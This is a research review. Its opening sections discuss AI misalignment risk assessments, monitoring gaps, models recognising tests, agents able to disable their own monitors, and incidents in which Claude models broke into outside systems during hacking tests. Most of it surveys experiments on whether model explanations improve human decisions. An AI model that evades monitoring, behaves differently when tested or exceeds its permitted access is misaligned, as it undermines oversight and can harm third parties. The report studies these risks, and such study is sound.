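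METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

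A developer can rule out a catastrophe without understanding how a model works if the model is too weak to cause one. This reason for accepting opacity weakens as models become more capable, and testers already struggle to establish the limits of what models can do. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend. Once evaluators can no longer say that a model is too weak to do great harm, a developer will need stronger evidence about how the model would use its abilities. METR found the current evidence about this inadequate.

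Delaying a public release would not remove this risk, because developers use their models internally first. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use than from use inside the company, where models may have access to its research and computers. For misalignment, the decision to use a model internally may therefore matter more than the decision to sell it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

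### Are tests, gradual release and monitoring enough?

The opposing view is that developers can manage current models by testing them, releasing them in stages and watching what they do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that the model's recognising that it was being tested was not the main reason for its better results. Its behaviour also improved on tests that were identical to requests a real user might send, which gave it nothing to recognise. Real use provides further evidence, since a company that uses a chatbot for customer service can judge it on thousands of ordinary conversations, and a developer can see far more. Staged access also limits the damage from unexpected faults. A fault in Mythos Preview would first have affected a few organisations that specialise in finding them.

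Defenders can also point out that developers respond to what they find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. After disclosing incidents of this kind, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic, 2026), but still released both versions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with the same rating for the next models, though he describes such judgments as "a function of vibes".

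The incidents also expose gaps in monitoring. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which happened in January, until August, when staff were collecting transcripts to share with METR. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The incidents also reverse the usual worry about tests. A model that mistakes a real company's computers for part of an exercise may do damage that it would otherwise avoid, so developers have to consider mistakes in both directions.

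Ordinary use is also poor evidence about rare situations, such as when an agent finds that it could disable its own monitor. For such situations, developers depend on staged tests, which the model may detect, and on monitors, which often read the model's written reasoning. The opposing view is therefore most convincing while models cannot do catastrophic harm. METR accepts current models for this reason.

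Google DeepMind anticipated this problem in its February 2025 safety framework, which describes two levels of skill at undermining human control. For the first level, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level such a monitor would no longer be enough, and Google wrote that it was still researching what to do.

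## Do explanations improve the decisions of people who use a model?

Some of the rules described earlier assume that people will spot a model's mistakes better if they can see the reasons for its recommendations. The FDA exempts some clinical software from review only if doctors can check the basis for its advice, and the EU's AI Act calls for the person overseeing a high-risk system to interpret its output and overrule it when necessary. Researchers have tested this assumption in dozens of experiments. People usually make better decisions with a model's output than without it, but adding an explanation improves their decisions very little on average, and it can make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

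### What an experiment has to compare

Suppose an insurer asks its staff to pick out false claims. They judge 65% of claims correctly by themselves, 75% when they see a model's verdict, and 75% when they see the verdict with a list of reasons. The reasons did not improve their accuracy. But a researcher who left out the verdict-only condition would see accuracy rise by ten percentage points and could wrongly credit the reasons.

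*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports experiments on two datasets in which a model's predictions generally improved people's decisions, but evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. The researchers note that without a group that saw only the predictions, they could reasonably but wrongly have credited the explanations with the improvement.

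The model's accuracy on its own also matters. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies that had reported gains from AI with explanations. In one study, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with a model that gave explanations. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time. The participants may have improved simply by deferring to the more accurate model, and anyone who cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the model alone.

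### House prices and product reviews

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate apartment prices. The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. One group had no model, and the other four saw predictions from a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its weights either shown or hidden. These four groups saw the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference between the groups on those apartments came from how the model was presented. The formula was itself interpretable, so the experiment didn't rely on a post-hoc explanation that might have misrepresented it.

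People who saw the weights of the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but seeing the weights did not help them estimate the prices of ten ordinary apartments. The groups with a model estimated those prices more accurately than the group without one, and most people would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's predictions.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, a flaw that anyone who saw the weights could have noticed. The researchers therefore included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overvalued. People who saw the weights corrected the price less than people who did not see them. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model did worse than people without one, and those who could see the weights did worst.

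A second experiment with lower prices gave much the same results. In the third, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction, using

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million, the weight they gave the prediction is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-input formula as to the hidden eight-input one. But people who saw the model's formula now corrected errors better than such people had in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had studied each apartment before the model's details could distract them. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared when a note on the screen pointed out the apartment's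 unusual layout.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, a neural network made the recommendations and LIME highlighted the words that had influenced it most. For the law questions, one of the researchers adapted explanations from a textbook.

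| Who judged the beer reviews | Share correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| Model alone | 84% |
| People who saw the model's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw the highlighted words | 88% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but explanations did not add to that gain. The results for book reviews and law questions were similar. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Replacing LIME's highlights with ones chosen by a person made no significant difference, so the quality of the explanations was probably not the main problem.

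### Fraud analysts and hospital clinicians

People paid a few dollars for an online task may read explanations less carefully than professionals do. In 2021 Sérgio Jesus and colleagues tested explanations with three fraud analysts, using real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts were slowest but most accurate when they saw only the transaction data. Adding the model's score made them faster but less accurate, and adding explanations from LIME, SHAP or a third method recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Comparing only the last two conditions would have made explanations look successful, even though the analysts were most accurate without the model.

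Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the test in conditions closer to the analysts' real work. For example, they measured results in money, so an error on a large order counted more than one on a small order. They found no evidence that explanations improved the analysts' decisions. The two studies reached different conclusions about the same methods, so a company should be wary of relying on an experiment that only resembles its own task.

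Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect people from a seriously faulty model. In their 2023 JAMA study, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from a normal model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to predict heart failure in patients with a high body-mass index. The explanations were heatmaps of the X-rays.

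| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The difference of about two points between the biased model with and without a heatmap could easily be due to chance. Some heatmaps marked areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which was a warning, but most of the harm remained. A hospital that required heatmaps before accepting an opaque network would have gained little protection against this kind of fault.

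### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer research mostly confirms this. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments on tasks with right and wrong answers. It expressed the effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary. If people average 70% on a task with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.5 would raise the average to 75%.

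| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained model against no model | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained model against the same support without explanation | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Same comparison, only experiments with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

On that task, a model with explanations would raise the average score by about five percentage points over no model, but by only about one point over a model without explanations. The largest benefit from explanation, 0.28, came from the experiments with the weakest methods, so the true average benefit may be smaller than 0.09.

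An earlier analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, covered only nine articles and found a similarly small effect that could have been due to chance. With more data, Haag detected a benefit, but it was too small to change the practical conclusion much. He also found no significant difference between feature attribution, counterfactual explanations and explanations that show similar cases. A few experiments had results far from the average, so explanations may still be worthwhile for particular tasks. Haag measured only whether decisions were correct, not time saved or lessons learned.

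In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Participants were right 37.0% of the time when they answered difficult questions alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they then saw an explanation. They would have done far better by always accepting the AI's answer, which the researchers had told them was right about 76% of the time. The sample was small, about 27 people judging from the test statistics.

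*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by language models did not change people's average accuracy. People who saw only a prediction followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, people followed the model more overall, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on correct ones. Fewer people outperformed the model when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral explanations or none.

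### Why explanations often fail to expose errors

An explanation cannot help people notice a mistake if they do not read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. In the second round of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, even though they had passed an ordinary attention check.

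In every one of those cases, the AI's suggestion matched the person's first choice, which was also correct, so the person had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the suggestion matched their first choice as when it did not. Explanations may therefore fail to expose unfair decisions, because a caseworker who shares a model's bias will already agree with its suggestion and probably won't look at the reasons.

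The 283 participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% for their first choice to 72.3% for their final one, which was about as accurate as the AI. These averages include a group that saw no explanations, so they measure the effect of the AI's help as a whole.

People who do read explanations may find them persuasive whether or not the model is right. Spillner and colleagues presented the same feature attributions as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a written text. When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, a text multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and a bar chart by about 4.9, although both estimates are very uncertain. Highlights had no clear effect. People without experience of AI who read a text switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong, so the text barely helped them tell good advice from bad. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research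 in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking their facts or logic. It proposes offering supportive explanations only when a user trusts the model too little.

Explanations also take time. In the same study of students, people took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice with highlights as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text. If a decision takes four seconds without an explanation, a text adds twelve seconds, or 100 minutes over 500 cases. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people took 140% longer to answer questions when they saw an elaborate diagram of a network's reasoning, but ordinary heatmaps did not slow them down. Staff who are short of time may skip the explanation, and the FDA expects automation bias to be worst under time pressure.

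Heatmaps are quick to read partly because they contain little information. A bright patch on a lung shows which area influenced the network's output but not which feature in that area did. A tumour, an old scar or the edge of a medical device could all produce the same patch. A radiologist who sees a tumour in the marked area may assume that the network detected it too. Marks can also direct her attention to the wrong place. Lago and colleagues mention a study in which readers of medical images did worse when they saw deliberately incorrect marks.

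*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of research on heatmaps, found that heatmaps helped less often when people had to judge an image than when the task was about the AI itself. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, but the details of the explanation mattered surprisingly little. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's weights became better at predicting its output but no better at predicting prices.

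### When explanations help

Explanations are most promising when they let people check an answer with less effort than working it out themselves. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this with mazes. A simulated AI told participants which exit to choose, and in some conditions an explanation showed the route. Following a marked route through a large maze takes much less effort than finding one, and a break in the route shows that the answer is wrong. The explanation made people less likely to accept wrong answers on hard mazes, but it made little difference on easy ones, which people could solve themselves. Explanations that were hard to follow also helped less, and offering more money for correct answers made people check more carefully.

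*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and a model together make better decisions than either would alone, because few explanations let the person verify the model's answer. For example, feature attributions for a refused loan might show that income counted for 40% and debt for 30%, but the loan officer cannot tell from this whether the applicant would have repaid. A doctor given a link to a treatment guideline, however, can check the model's recommendation against it.

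This may account for one of the better results for heatmaps. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that factory workers looking for faulty electronics and radiologists looking for lung lesions both did better with heatmaps than with the model's output alone. A worker can look at the marked part of a circuit board and see whether it has a fault. Jabbour's clinicians had a harder job because they had to decide which disease had caused the changes on an X-ray, and knowing where the changes were was not enough to tell them.

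People must also be willing to check the AI's claims. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged factual claims with help from an AI and could consult both its explanation and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more used the explanation more and the evidence less, though the relationships were weak, and trust accounted for only 7–8% of the differences between people. One participant, also quoted in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A fluent explanation that increases trust may therefore discourage people from looking at the evidence that would expose an error.

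Counterfactual explanations have had mixed results. Cau (2025) found that they improved people's accuracy on loan decisions, even though participants understood them less well than other explanations. Feature attributions did not improve accuracy. A loan officer can learn from a counterfactual that a slightly higher income would have reversed the model's answer, which means the case is close. However, the counterfactual explanations in Haag's analysis had an average effect very close to zero, so a lender cannot assume it would see the same benefit.

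Explanations may help more once people have learned to use them, and most experiments may end before then. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that other researchers had collected. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions and never told participants whether they had been right. They compared each team of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. Teams given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations. Teams given both explanations and feedback did better by 0.30, though that estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be zero or below.

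Someone who learns the outcome of each decision could discover, for example, that the model is usually wrong when it relies heavily on a student's age. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned who received it, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every question whether they had been right. Their participants outperformed the model, as Berger and colleagues would expect, but those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the model's confidence. Feedback may therefore help people work with a model whether or not they see explanations.

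In many jobs, including lending, useful feedback comes late or not at all. A bank could have its loan officers practise on old loans whose outcomes it knows, including some that the model got wrong.

### Radiologists' preferences and their decisions

People often want explanations even when the explanations don't change their decisions. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026), ten radiologists from eight UK institutions each staged lung cancer in three patients, recording the extent of the tumour and whether the cancer had spread to lymph nodes or other organs. They chose a stage, saw a recommendation from a simulated AI and could revise their choice. Then they saw an explanation and could revise it again.

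The explanation was a heatmap, a plot of general concepts that the AI had supposedly learned, or a decision tree showing the steps that led to a stage. A consultant radiologist had based the recommendations and explanations on real reports, and the researchers altered one recommendation for each participating radiologist to create a disagreement. Participants rated how likely they were to adopt such a system compared with one that gave no explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 meant no difference. The median ratings were 5 for heatmaps, 4.5 for concept plots and 4 for decision trees.

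Only one of about thirty explanations led a radiologist to change the stage. This does not prove that the explanations were useless, since a radiologist who is already right has no reason to change her answer. In interviews, participants said they used the heatmaps to check whether the AI had found the right lesions. But the researchers measured willingness to adopt, usefulness and confidence, not whether the explanations made the final staging more accurate. Because no real model was involved, the study also provides no evidence about how well people would cope with unfaithful explanations.

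The radiologists' preferences could lead a hospital to choose the wrong type of explanation. When a concept plot revealed that the AI was using an oversimplified rule, participants often blamed the plot instead of the AI. Concept plots were the least popular type, partly because they were hard to read, but they exposed faults that a heatmap could not. Bansal and colleagues found a similar gap between ratings and results. On the beer reviews, 57% of people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence rated its help as useful. Among people who also saw human-written explanations, which included counterarguments in doubtful cases, 70% did, but they were not significantly more accurate.

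Preferences still matter, because a doctor cannot benefit from a tool she refuses to use. Experiments usually show everyone the model's output, so they miss any benefit from persuading people to use it. Suppose a model would reduce staging errors from 12% to 8% if every radiologist used it, but half ignore it unless it comes with explanations. Without explanations, errors would fall only to 10%. Adding them could bring errors down to 8% by persuading the other half to use the model, even if nobody learned anything from the explanations. Persuading people to use a model as poor as Epic's first sepsis model would do harm. Before paying for explanations, a hospital could give some of its radiologists the output alone and others the output with explanations, include cases that the model gets wrong, and compare the groups' error rates.

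## How do the explanations researchers produce differ from those practitioners need?

Most methods for explaining a neural network give narrow information, such as how much each input contributed to one output. Practitioners usually want to know something else, such as what is causing a fault, whether to trust the network on a particular case, or what to do next. Practitioners described this mismatch in interviews published in 2020, and more recent interviews and surveys suggest that it persists.

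### What practitioners said in earlier interviews

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about fifty people from around thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. In organisations that used explanations, the readers were mostly the engineers who had built the model, and they were looking for faults before deployment. The people whose loans or insurance depended on the model rarely saw the explanations.

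Some organisations had tried to go further. One in insurance wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced the price its model set for them, but the calculation was too slow to run for each driver. When engineers let it finish, it often picked out a few very unusual drivers who influenced everybody's price, so a customer could learn nothing from it about people like her.

Another company used heatmaps to check networks that detect drivers' facial expressions in video. The heatmaps showed that a network meant to detect raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Engineers could learn this from a few videos, but the company had 100 million frames, and its vice president of AI said that combining heatmaps across videos gave almost no information.

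Organisations also had reasons not to share explanations: the explanations often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, and some could help an outsider reconstruct private training data. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted an explanation for. Most of those already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average company.

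For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies and found that much of the work of understanding a model happens between colleagues. They describe "builders", who develop the model, "breakers", such as doctors, product managers and auditors, who look for problems in it, and "consumers", who use its output. At one bank, builders went through the list of possible inputs with business staff before any model existed. Builders also spent a lot of time comparing versions of a model and had no standard tools for doing so.

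Several interviewees had tried LIME and SHAP and felt uneasy about them. One said LIME gave very different results on each run. Others had problems that an explanation of a single output could not solve. An engineer might see a strange prediction and not know whether the fault lay in the model or in the software that fed it data. Sales staff at a bank wanted to know how to turn a refused loan into an approved one, and doctors wanted to know what they could change about a patient's condition.

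In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) tried to list what users ask. They interviewed 20 designers and other staff who worked on AI products at IBM, and collected 170 questions. Users asked why the model gave a certain output, why it did not give a different one, and what would have changed it, which are the questions explanation methods address. They also asked how large the training sample was, whether it left out important groups, how often the model was wrong, and what its output meant.

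A company can answer many of these further questions about an opaque network from its records and tests. Even when users asked "why", they often had a practical purpose. One designer worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users could do nothing about bad weather, but they might solve a smaller problem with a quick phone call. A list of the inputs that most affected the prediction would help only if it distinguished these cases. The study covered one company and relied on designers to report what users wanted, so it may have missed questions that users never raised with the designers.

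*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 doctors who also did research and 12 policy researchers who studied models for decisions such as loan approvals. All had themselves used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, and all liked getting some understanding of a complex model. But 24 of the 26 said, before the interviewers suggested it, that they wanted a dialogue in which they could ask follow-up questions. The same number disliked having no idea how accurate an explanation was.

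Language models have since made the dialogue much easier to build. A company can connect a chatbot to its loan model and let staff ask any question they like. The request for accuracy is harder to meet. The chatbot's answers could lead people to rely on the loan model even when it is wrong, as in the experiments on explanations written by language models. A doctor who can question a model but has no measure of how accurate the answers are may therefore be worse off than one with a crude chart she distrusts.

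### Language technology and trucks

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who worked with software that processes text, ten from industry and five from universities. Their projects included detecting hate speech and matching CVs to jobs. Eleven of them said the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their purposes.

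SHAP and LIME were still the most common methods. For text, they change or remove words and record how the output changes. This is practical for a small network that labels a comment as hateful or harmless, but interviewees found it infeasible for large language models. If an explanation takes 1,000 runs, a small classifier can finish them in seconds, and there is only one label to explain. A language model needs far more computation for each run, and a one-page answer contains hundreds of words, each of which depends on the words before it.

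The interviewees also described problems that a faster method would not fix. An engineer who sees which words in a medical record affected a diagnosis may not know enough medicine to tell whether they should have. Experts rarely write explanations to compare with the software's, because this is expensive. People in industry found it hard to work out what the EU's AI Act required of them. The researchers contacted 94 experts to get these interviews, and those with complaints may have been more willing to talk.

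Some teams have trouble writing down what they want from an explanation. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) asked eight people at the manufacturer Daimler Truck to draft requirements for explaining a safety feature that monitors the side of a truck. The participants had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and their brainstorming drifted towards familiar topics such as performance. They then struggled to turn their ideas into testable requirements. It is easy to test whether a warning appears within half a second, but to test whether a driver "understands" the warning, the team must first decide what the driver should be able to do as a result, such as tell a cyclist from a sensor fault. The results are preliminary and come from a single company, but the problem resembles one that Bhatt and colleagues found six years earlier.

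### What researchers publish

Moshkovitz and colleagues compared this demand with what researchers produce. They selected 617 papers on explaining or interpreting models from three leading machine-learning conferences and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims.

| What the paper claimed to do | Share of the 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
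| Show a practical benefit, such as finding faults in a model | 76% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful to the model | 56% |
| Include a study with human users | 11% |
| Give a formal definition of what it means to explain or interpret a model | 11% |

Most researchers try to show that their methods are useful, but usually in experiments without users. They might show that a method finds a fault they planted in a network, without checking whether an engineer who didn't know about the fault would find it too.

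The percentages are approximate. The researchers checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If Gemini wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers that had none, nearly half of the 11% would be mistakes. But the analysis left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. In smaller samples from a computer vision conference and a language technology conference, the share was about 19%.

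Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of these, 71% had used feature attribution, the main subject of 18% of the papers, and 12% had used mechanistic interpretability, the main subject of 19%. Respondents chose their methods mainly because they were easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%), and only 29% cited rigorous research. Researchers may simply be ahead of practice, as they should be, but given how respondents chose, more papers on new methods will not necessarily change what people use.

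Fifteen of the 34 respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked whether their explanations were correct. Yet 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately.

These answers are compatible if the respondents used explanations as clues. Suppose a developer's model performs badly, and an attribution method suggests that it relies on a column of dates. She finds that half the dates are in the wrong format, and fixing them improves the model. This is good evidence that the clue was right, even if she cannot judge the method in general. If the clue had been wrong, she would have lost an afternoon. A patient or loan applicant cannot test an explanation this way. More than half the respondents also wanted their explanations to increase trust, which an incorrect explanation can do as well as a correct one.

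Only three respondents, or 8.8%, named compliance with regulations as a goal. But 24 of the respondents were academics and just six worked in industry, so the figure doesn't show that regulation matters little to companies. The finance professionals that Evite and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, treated compliance as a precondition. The survey respondents also chose to take part, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to do so. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanation tools that they misunderstood and misused.

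### Five audiences and their questions

The mismatch depends on the audience. Suppose a council uses a network to rank requests for home care, and the network puts an 84-year-old widow near the bottom. The developer, the person who validates the network before deployment, the care manager who works with it, the widow and the regulator each want to know something different.

| Audience | Question | What feature attribution supplies | What mechanistic work might supply |
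|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why do people who live alone rank too low, and how can I fix it? | The inputs that lowered their scores | The internal parts that lowered them, which the developer could try to alter |
| Validator | Will the network still work next winter? | Signs that it relies on implausible inputs | A warning when a case is unlike the training data |
| Professional user | Should I overrule this ranking? | The inputs that counted most for this woman | A signal that the network may be wrong about her |
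| Affected person | Is my record wrong, and what can I do? | Each input's share of the blame | Very little that she could use |
| Regulator | Does the network treat everyone lawfully? | A separate list for each applicant | Possibly, one day, proof that the network lacks a forbidden mechanism |

The developer gets the most from existing methods. If attribution shows that the network gives weight to past phone calls to the council, she may realise that people with relatives to call on their behalf are ranking higher. She can remove that input, retrain the network and see whether people who live alone move up. She might not need mechanistic interpretability, since retraining a small network takes little compute. It could be more useful for a large language model, where retraining takes a lot of compute and can cause new faults.

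The validator mostly needs outcome validation, to find out how often the network is wrong and about whom. A list of inputs is a useful supplement, because it could reveal the phone calls before the network does any harm.

The care manager can use attribution if it identifies something she can check. If the list includes "no hospital stay in the past year", she can ring the widow and learn of a week's stay in a hospital whose records never reached the council. A list that gives only percentages for age and postcode leaves her nothing to check.

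The widow needs to see her record and learn what would change the result. A counterfactual explanation comes closer to this than attribution, but it can be faithful to the model and still useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of advice to change one's age or race. In the council's case, the explanation might be that three more phone calls would have moved the widow up. That would be true, but it would encourage everyone to phone more often without directing care to the people who need it.

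A regulator has to judge how the network treats thousands of people, which is hard to do from explanations of individual rankings. Orgad and colleagues say policymakers and auditors need summaries of the whole system. Regulators would also like to verify that a network lacks a dangerous or unlawful mechanism, but Orgad and colleagues describe this problem as largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public. For now, the regulator could learn more by checking whether low-ranked people who lived alone later needed emergency care more often than other low-ranked people.

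Practitioners' complaints can still help developers. If several care managers report that the listed reasons make no sense for people who live alone, the developer knows to check those cases first.

### Why the mismatch persists

Orgad and colleagues blame the research community's incentives. A researcher can publish a new method without showing that anyone can use it, but reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful in practice, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as not useful enough by at least one reviewer.

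Other areas of machine learning also reward novelty, but a new image classifier has to do better than existing ones on a shared test, so researchers quickly learn whether it is an improvement. Explanation methods have no agreed test. There are several tests of faithfulness, for example, and a method can pass one and fail another. Practitioners therefore have little evidence for choosing between methods, which may be why many choose the one with the best documentation.

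Researchers also tend to work in simplified settings. Many mechanistic studies of language models examine how a model, often a small one, picks a single next word. Someone who runs a customer service chatbot wants to know why it promised a refund halfway through a long conversation, and a result about one word may not apply.

Orgad and colleagues object that researchers often compare a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods, and not with simpler alternatives. They cite AxBench, a set of tests of methods for changing how a language model behaves, in which rewriting the prompt or training the model a little further often worked better than methods based on the model's internal activity. A company that wants its chatbot to stop giving legal advice will try a new instruction first, and if that works, it has no reason to use anything more complicated.

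Access is another obstacle, because most mechanistic methods need a model's weights and internal activity. Anthropic could suppress signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it owns the model, but a hospital that uses a developer's language model over the internet sees only the text it sends and receives. Only the developer can give the hospital more access, and it may have commercial reasons not to.

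Researchers are only partly responsible for this gap. The designers at IBM told Liao and colleagues that product teams had release dates to meet and were reluctant to spend time on explanations. Some companies also worried about exposing trade secrets or creating legal problems. Doctors who used one product cared most that it did not interrupt their work, so even a good explanation got in their way if it added another screen.

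### Usefulness, proxy tasks and curiosity

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) called this an awkward time for the field because its successes were multiplying while outsiders remained sceptical or dismissive. Researchers disagree about how to respond.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want fewer new methods and more work on foundations. They say a paper should state what it explains and to whom, make claims that an experiment could disprove, and test the explanation on the intended users' task. They accept that user studies are slow and expensive, so they suggest developing automatic measures and checking these against people's performance. For instance, if explanations that score well for stability also help auditors find more errors, researchers could use the stability score instead of user studies to evaluate other tools for auditors.

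Orgad and colleagues would judge research by the actions it makes possible, rating how precisely it specifies an action and how much evidence there is that the action works. A claim like "This could help make models safer" scores low on both. In one of their better examples, researchers estimated how much each human demonstration helped or harmed a robot's learning, dropped the harmful ones, and got the best results to date with only 33% of the original data. In another example, researchers extracted new chess ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

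Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem on a current model that stands in for its real goal, and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning.

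The team came to this view partly through its work with sparse autoencoders, networks that break another network's activity into features. It spent much of 2024 improving them and measured progress by how accurately they reproduced the original activity. The scores rose, but the team could not tell what a better score would let anyone do. It learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, it had expected a classifier built on their features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but when researchers already knew what they were looking for, simpler methods usually worked better. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, the most effective direction came from one pair of contrasting prompts, not from an autoencoder.

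A proxy task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test full of such statements but miss a model that deceived people more carefully.

The team also uses "pragmatic" in a particular sense. Its goal is to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, and mainly other safety researchers would use its results. The team could succeed completely without producing anything for the care manager or the widow. Orgad and colleagues use a broader standard that includes doctors, auditors and ordinary users.

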